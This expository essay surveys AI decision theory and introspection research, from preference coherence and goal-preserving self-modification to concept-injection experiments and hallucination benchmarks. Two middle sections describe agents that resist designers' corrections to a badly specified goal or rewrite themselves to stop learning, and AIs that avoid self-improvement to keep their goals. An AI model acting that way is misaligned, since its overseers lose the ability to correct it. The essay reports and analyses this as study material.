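John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how either compares with anchovy. In a simplified version of the argument, they are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy. If they have mushroom, someone will offer them anchovy instead, and if they have anchovy, someone will offer pepperoni. John vetoes the first exchange and David the second, so they keep what they started with. John's expected utility is 1.5, and David's is 2.

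Suppose they agree beforehand that neither will use his veto. They then get anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time, which gives John an expected utility of 2 and David 2.5. Anchovy comes up as often as before, but pepperoni has replaced mushroom. If the numbers don't balance so neatly, they can choose at random which vetoes to give up, with the probabilities set so that both still gain. Wentworth and his co-author conclude that a system with such gaps in its preferences has a reason to fill them, by contract or by modifying itself, until it behaves like a single utility maximiser. They acknowledge that the argument assumes the members agree about which offers are likely, and that a realistic contract would have to adapt to new information.

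The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes the premise that such agents are wasteful. His *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) reviews the theorems cited to support it. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, states that an agent maximises expected utility exactly when its preferences satisfy four axioms. The theorem doesn't mention waste or exploitation. One of the axioms, completeness, requires the agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them.

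Indifference is easy to confuse with having no preference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will choose whichever pot we add a dollar to. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose if we add a dollar to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and completeness rules it out.

There is a money-pump argument for completeness as well:

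1. The agent can have the egg and a dollar, or move on to a second choice.
2. At the second choice, it can have the album or the egg without the dollar.

The agent has no preference between the album and either version of the egg, so it may pass up the egg with the dollar and then take the egg without it, losing a dollar for nothing. Thornley's remedy is a policy of never choosing an option worse than one already turned down. An agent with this policy takes the album after passing up the egg with the dollar. This doesn't go against its preferences, since it doesn't prefer the egg to the album. Thornley shows that an agent with this policy never falls for such a money pump and never has to act against its preferences, provided that its preferences are transitive, it knows which choices are coming, and it can predict its own later choices.

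The policy prevents losses, but it doesn't obviously capture the gains in the pizza example, where the committee never turns down pepperoni in favour of mushroom. An agent could capture them without changing its preferences by choosing a complete plan in advance and sticking to it, but an observer might then struggle to distinguish it from an agent that had merged its goals. The dispute matters for safety because Thornley has proposed using incomplete preferences to build AIs that people can shut down. If AIs tend to fill the gaps in their preferences, that protection may not last.

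Harsanyi's theorem has a version that allows preferences to leave some options unranked. In *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences*, Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2014) represent both the individuals' and society's preferences by sets of utility functions instead of single ones. The robot could use this idea to end the loss without choosing a weight for the planner. It would consider every weight between 20% and 80% and change its plans only if the change is better under all of them. A parcel is then worth between 1.2 and 3.3 kWh. Collecting a parcel on the way is better under every weight in the range, so the robot collects it. Going back for a missed parcel is better under only some of the weights, so the robot leaves it behind.

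Gaps in preferences also affect how an AI should learn about its goals. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that the data used to align AI systems usually come from people who had to choose between two answers and couldn't call them incomparable. A perfectly rational person can then look error-prone. An AI that inferred its own exchange rates between goals from forced choices could similarly mistake a gap for a precise but unreliable rate.

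### Whether the merged agent keeps its goal

A merger is of little use if the next rewrite undoes it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, work out when an agent that can rewrite itself at any moment will keep its goal. They describe three kinds of agent, which differ in how they evaluate the future:

| Agent | Which goal it uses to judge the future | Whose choices it expects | What it does |
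|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goal it will have then | Its present self's | Adopts a goal that is always satisfied |
| Ignorant | Its present goal | Its present self's | May rewrite itself by accident |
| Realistic | Its present goal | Its future self's | Keeps its goal in practice |

A chess program that is rewarded for winning might discover that it can replace its goal by typing a command. A hedonistic program uses the command to set its utility to 1 whatever happens. If each later step counts for 90% of the one before, its total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10, which is the highest possible score, and it no longer has any reason to play good chess. An ignorant program doesn't take into account that a new goal would change its moves, so it is indifferent to whether it types the command.

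A realistic program foresees that it would play worse after the change, which is bad by its present goal, so it doesn't type the command. The general proof shows step by step that an optimal agent doesn't choose a rewritten version that would act worse by the original goal in some situation that could arise next, because choosing that version has a lower expected value than staying the same. The agent may still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code.

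Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent knows the consequences of every modification, which is a lot of self-knowledge. An agent that had to prove those consequences would face the Löbian obstacle. The guarantee also covers only situations that the agent actually reaches, and it requires perfectly optimal choices. An agent that estimates which rewrites are good can still drift from its goal over many updates.

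The theorem also assumes that the agent has a single present goal, which the robot lacks before it merges. Suppose the reflex is in control and is realistic in this sense. It prefers a merger to the old cycle, because a merger saves 2 kWh, but deleting the planner would serve it even better, because the robot would then never collect the parcel. The control rule therefore also determines which part does the rewriting, and that part may have no reason to give the other a fair weight.

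The theorem implies that mistakes are harder to correct after the merger. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to change a badly specified goal. If its goal is supposed to change as it learns, it may even rewrite itself to stop learning. A merged robot that later found its school-zone reflex would have no reason to restore it, because its new goal gives the reflex no weight. It would be better to look for missing parts before merging, or to make the merged goal give some weight to later corrections.

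### An AI that would rather not improve

If an AI can't foresee what a rewrite would do to its goals, it may prefer not to rewrite itself. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib makes this argument about self-improvement in general. He argues that a more capable AI threatens the AI that builds it for the same reasons that it threatens people.

An AI can't reliably pass on its goals by giving its successor a copy of its own training objective, because training often produces goals that differ from the objective. In an experiment that Salib cites, an AI learned to open chests with keys in an environment where keys were scarce. Later, in an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for. Similarly, an AI rewarded for making paper clips might come to value bending metal. If it trained a better successor on the same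 objective, the successor might discover that casting clips is more efficient and come to value casting instead. By the first AI's standards, the successor would be a failure. The first AI can't copy its real goal directly either, because that goal is spread over billions of parameters that nobody can interpret.

Salib expects AIs to become able to recognise this risk before they can improve themselves or align the improved versions, because most people can understand the risk, but few can improve AI and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that AI progress will pause at around human level, if the AIs have any influence over it. If alignment were easier than self-improvement, AIs would have no reason to pause, but people should then be able to solve alignment too.

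One objection is that an AI that modifies itself isn't creating a rival. Salib, posting as petersalib, answers that the risk is the same, because an AI whose goals had changed would not want to change them back. Another objection is that an AI can become more capable without retraining, for example by running on faster chips or making copies of itself. Salib grants that faster hardware is relatively safe, though he thinks even this might change an AI's goals. Copies are less safe than they seem, because each copy is a competitor if the goal is "maximise the metal that *I* bend".

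A single AI that was reckless, or wrong about its successor, might also be enough to start the process. Salib replies that there may be few AIs and that they may be able to coordinate by reading each other's code, though he notes that this could require solving the same problem of interpretation. He also accepts that people might build more capable AIs without AI help.

The argument is strongest for an AI that would have to retrain its whole network to merge its goals, and weaker for one that can change a single readable rule and leave everything else as it was. Even then, the AI has to weigh the benefit against the chance of a mistake. Suppose the robot has 50,000 parcels left to collect, each requiring 1 kWh on the way, and without a merger would waste another 2 kWh on each of 1,000 of them. If a parcel is worth 2.25 kWh, a successful merger saves 2,000 kWh, while a merger that left the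 robot with no interest in parcels would lose 62,500 kWh of value. The merger is worth the risk only if the chance of that failure is below 3.2%.

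## What language models know about themselves

The parcel robot could get its two exchange rates from a log of its trips, but a language model doesn't normally have a record of its past behaviour. People can instead ask it about itself in plain English, and it will nearly always give a fluent answer. The answer alone is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because models learn from text in which people constantly describe their own minds. Even a true answer may be memorised, since a model can correctly describe itself as a neural network without examining anything.

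Researchers compare models' reports about themselves with facts they can establish independently. They can check a model's prediction of its own behavior against what it then does, alter its internal activity and ask about the change, or train a habit into it and ask it to describe the habit.

### Predicting its own answers

In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model to make the same predictions from records of the first one's behaviour. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the first model's predictions were more accurate. If self-prediction required only finding patterns in past behaviour, the second model should have done equally well.

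Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that such a model uses something an outsider lacks, but they think it may just be simulating itself. Similarly, if you ask someone how they would answer the question "What is the capital of Peru?", they will think of Lima and tell you, without having to examine their own mind.

Later results are mixed. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that models need much less training data to explain themselves than to explain other models. But when Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical, each model's answers matched its own probabilities for those sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

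Another apparent example of self-knowledge involves temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. In 2025 Comsa and Shanahan reported that a model could write a sentence and then correctly report its temperature. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) had four models judge the temperature from the prompt and the finished sentence, including sentences that other models had written. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), models judging their own sentences were no more accurate than models judging other models' sentences. The models also generally reported a low temperature when the prompt asked for a "factual" sentence, so they seem to have relied on the kind of sentence.

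Philosophers use the term *privileged access* for a way of knowing your own mind that other people don't have. You can know that you are hungry without watching yourself walk to the fridge, but other people have to infer it from your behavior. A model's self-report shows privileged access only if it is more accurate than what an outsider could work out from the same evidence.

Singh and colleagues applied this standard to experiments in which models seemed to read their own internal activity. In one, by Ji-An and colleagues, a model sees sentences labelled according to its internal activity when it processed them, then has to label new ones. Simple classifiers that used only the words did at least as well as the models. When Singh and colleagues based the labels on an arbitrary pattern of activity, unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than if it had always chosen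 the more common label.

Another experiment measured how strongly a model holds on to a fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, when its prompt claims that the capital is Rome. Gemma 3 correctly predicted the category of its own result 48% of the time. A classifier that received only the words "France" and "Rome" was correct 57% of the time. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifier used simple clues, such as how common the names are.

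### Putting a thought into a model

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first released *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) in October 2025. The paper uses a method that changes a model's internal state directly, so the text the model reads contains no evidence of the change. As a model processes text, each of its layers computes long lists of numbers, called activations. Lindsey recorded the activations for "Tell me about dust", subtracted the average for other words, and treated the difference as the model's representation of dust. Adding this difference to the activations in an unrelated conversation makes the model more likely to talk about dust.

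Lindsey told each model that researchers could inject "thoughts" in this way and asked whether it detected one. To succeed, the model had to name the concept, but only after reporting an injection, so that it couldn't infer the injection from its own words. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 control trials without an injection, none of the production models reported one.

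To check whether the injection made "yes" a more likely answer to any question, Lindsey injected the same concepts while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions that it normally answers with "no". He found no increase in "yes" answers.

The model still failed in most trials. After an injection of "ocean", it answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Stronger injections made it rave about the concept or produce gibberish. When Lindsey skipped the explanation and just asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, only two of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the concept.

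Another of Lindsey's experiments made a model wrong about its own intentions. Lindsey inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into a conversation as if the model had said it. When asked about the word, the model called it an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations from *before* that word, the model accepted the word as intentional. So the model's account of what it had meant to say depended on its earlier internal activity, as a real memory would, and anyone able to edit that activity could make the account false.

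*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found the same ability in models with public parameters, again with no false alarms, and traced how it works. By default, certain "gate" features make the model answer "no". Features in earlier layers respond to a disturbance and suppress the gate features. Models with only their initial training on text lack this circuit. Removing the patterns that make a model refuse requests improved detection by 53%, and adding a small trained adjustment improved it by 75%, even for concepts not included in the training.

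Detecting an injection is easier than identifying it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) tested 821 concepts at many layers and strengths, with 61,575 trials for one model. It concluded that models can detect that something happened without being able to tell what.

### A signal that doesn't reach the answer

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) reports a much more negative result for eight smaller models. Ferrara altered part of a model's computation while it worked on an ordinary test question and asked it whether anything had changed. Ferrara then compared the answers with those from unaltered runs, so a model that always reports a change gets no credit.

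One way to measure detection is to pair altered and unaltered runs at random and calculate the fraction of pairs in which the altered run gets the higher score, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

| Where Ferrara looked for the alteration | How well it showed |
|---|---|
| The models' yes-or-no answers | 0.5007 |
| One model's stated confidence in its answer | 0.647 |
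| The answers of a model trained to report such alterations | About 1 |
| A simple classifier reading two models' activations | 75% and 95.8% correct |

Models can have information about an alteration without putting it into their answers. The model in the second row gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, but with less confidence after an alteration. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers injected a concept during one turn of a conversation, removed it, and then asked the model about it. The model's most likely answer was "no" whether or not a concept had been injected, but the injection changed how probable that answer was.

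*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes the same gap for an injected pattern that represents pain. The pattern changes the model's behaviour, and a model can learn to name it without error. Without that training, models reported it no more often than in matched control trials, with one exception, where the excess was 2.2 percentage points. A model's failure to mention such a state is therefore poor evidence that the state is absent, though these results don't settle whether a model can feel pain.

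Ferrara's largest model had about 15 billion parameters, so these results may not hold for the biggest systems. Factors other than size also matter, since Singh and colleagues reproduced Lindsey's pattern in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters but not in a Qwen model with 72 billion.

### Detecting an injection or detecting something odd

In Lindsey's experiment, the claims "someone has altered my activations" and "something here is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues separated the two claims with a "gaslight" condition, in which they left the activations alone but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept and wanted to relate everything to it.

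Llama and Qwen 3, the two models that had best reproduced Lindsey's result, frequently reported manipulated text as an injected thought. When Singh and colleagues added "the text was manipulated" as a possible answer, the models still couldn't tell manipulated text from injected thoughts. Llama mostly chose "injection", and its accuracy was close to chance. Qwen 3 mostly answered that nothing had happened.

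Singh and colleagues don't conclude that these models can't introspect. A model might register what is in its own states without knowing how that content got there. People make similar mistakes. Ferrara cites experiments in which people failed to notice that someone had swapped the outcome of their choice.

Singh and colleagues also argue that privileged access isn't enough for introspection in a strong sense. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever its activations exceed a certain size uses internal information that no outsider has, and it may be very accurate. But like a smoke alarm, it detects a condition without understanding it. Singh and colleagues want evidence that a model also represents its states *as* its own. They would look inside the network for a monitoring process that researchers can separate from the process it monitors.

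*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) makes it less plausible that models rely on a single general detector to notice changes to their internal processing. The researchers altered models' processing at one position in a text, without changing the text, and asked the models which position it was. They identified one group of components that influences whether a model reports an alteration and another that influences which position it reports. A single general detector could not locate the alteration, but separate detectors at each position could.

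For many practical purposes, an alarm is enough. The robot on the hill needed accurate exchange rates, whether or not it represented them as its own. The distinction matters more when people rely on a model's account of itself in situations where nobody has checked it, because a shortcut that works in the tested cases may fail elsewhere.

### Habits that nobody described

Knowing one's own tendencies is the most useful kind of self-knowledge for merging goals. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of a behaviour, such as choosing risky bets. The examples never described the behaviour, but the models could then describe it, for instance by calling themselves risk-seeking.

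Plunkett and colleagues tested an ability even closer to what the robot needed. According to Singh and colleagues, Plunkett's team trained models to make decisions using randomly chosen weights for different features. For example, a model might learn that one extra room in a flat is worth as much as a ten-minute shorter commute. The models reported these weights accurately, even though they couldn't have guessed them from common sense. Plunkett and colleagues caution that the models may have stored facts about themselves during training rather than monitoring their decisions as they make them. Stored facts would be good enough for a merger unless later training had made them out of date.

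Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, looked for the smallest change that produces such self-descriptions. They froze the model and trained only a *rank-1 adapter*, which is about the simplest addition one can make to a layer. If x is the list of numbers entering the layer, the adapter adds

(a · x) b

to its output, where a and b are fixed lists learned in training. The product a · x is a single number, so the adapter can only push the activations along one direction, b, by a larger or smaller amount. This was enough to produce both the behaviour and the ability to describe it, and adding one fixed list of numbers to the activations reproduced nearly all of the effect.

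One possible explanation is that a push towards "risk" makes a model both choose risky bets and describe itself as "risky" when asked. The description would be true, and it would change if the habit changed, even though the model hadn't observed its own choices.

When a single internal influence drives both a model's decision and its report on that decision, whether this counts as introspection depends on the test. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* proposes checking whether the decision and the report share the same computation, which favors calling this introspection. Singh and colleagues require a separate monitoring process, so their test counts against it. Shared computation seems more useful for predicting what a model will do, because a separate monitor could be wrong about the process it monitors.

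Bozoukov and colleagues also found that the self-descriptions are specific to each domain, with independent representations for different tasks. So a model that accurately describes its attitude to risk may be unable to describe another habit, much as the robot's summer log left out its behaviour near schools.

### When a model should say it doesn't know

A model that can't explain how it reaches its answers may still know roughly how likely they are to be right, and this is enough for an important decision. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs 3, and "I don't know" earns nothing. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering is worth on average

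p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3 points.

This is positive only if p is above 75%. More generally, if the model loses c points for a mistake, it should answer when p is above c/(c + 1).

The model doesn't need to know p exactly. If it is 95% likely to be right but estimates 80%, it answers anyway and loses nothing. Only errors that put its estimate on the wrong side of 75% matter. Consider a model that faces 100 questions of varying difficulty:

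| Questions | How often the model is right | Points from answering them |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 95% | +32 |
| 30 | 65% | −12 |
| 30 | 30% | −54 |

Three versions of a model can know the same facts and score differently because their confidence differs. The version with accurate confidence answers the first 40 questions and earns 32 points. The second version thinks it has an 80% chance of being right on each of the next 30, when the real chance is 65%, so it answers those too and ends up with 20. The third is sure of everything, so it answers all 100 and ends up with −34, which is worse than answering none.

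With a penalty of only 1 point, the model that answers everything would have earned 33 points and looked quite good. If mistakes carry no penalty, guessing is worthwhile at any confidence above zero, so training that rewards right answers and treats mistakes like abstentions teaches a model to guess.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models give a wrong answer instead of admitting that they don't know. Its AA-Omniscience test has 3,000 private questions, which models answer without search or other tools, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model doesn't get right.

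Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives enough detail to rescore two models. On the version of the test in use that September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 63% right and had a hallucination rate of 51%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon got 50% right, with a rate of 15%. For every 1,000 questions, this works out at about:

| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score if a mistake costs 1 | Score if a mistake costs 3 |
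|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 630 | 189 | 181 | 441 | 63 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 500 | 75 | 425 | 425 | 275 |

Astra gives 244 more answers than Argon but only 130 more correct ones, a success rate of 53% on the additional answers. When a wrong answer loses 1 point, these answers raise Astra's score slightly, and the two models score nearly the same. With the higher penalty, they lower Astra's score substantially.

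In October the firm introduced a revised set of questions. The rates below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and, for the GPT-6.2 models, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). A model with accuracy A and hallucination rate h answers a fraction h(1 − A) of the questions wrong, so with a penalty of 3 its net score is positive only if A is above 3h/(1 + 3h). The last column gives this threshold.

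| Model | Hallucination rate | Accuracy needed to break even if a mistake costs 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50% | 60% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% | 62% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 64% |

Carbon's accuracy was 58%, ten points above Argon's, so it is well above its threshold. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy, after Claude Fable 5.2, but it guessed on more than half of the questions it couldn't get right. Knowing more facts evidently doesn't make a model better at recognising which ones it doesn't know.

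These rates depend on more than self-knowledge. A model that answers when it is 60% sure may have judged its chances correctly but used a threshold suited to a lower penalty for wrong answers. A low rate doesn't by itself show good judgement, since a model could achieve it by abstaining on many questions it would have got right. The rates also depend on which questions are asked. Argon's rate was 15% in September and 4% in October. By October, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), the firm had removed questions that had become too easy or were public, added new ones, and corrected ambiguous or faulty ones.

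These failures come from how developers train models and how researchers test them, not from Gödel's theorems, which don't apply to a system that guesses. Researchers can count how often a model is right when it claims to be 80% sure. Better training has already reduced some of the failures, whereas it could not change a mathematical limit. Ferrara's models couldn't report alterations, but a model trained to do so was almost perfect. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI cut its models' hallucination rate from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra without losing accuracy.
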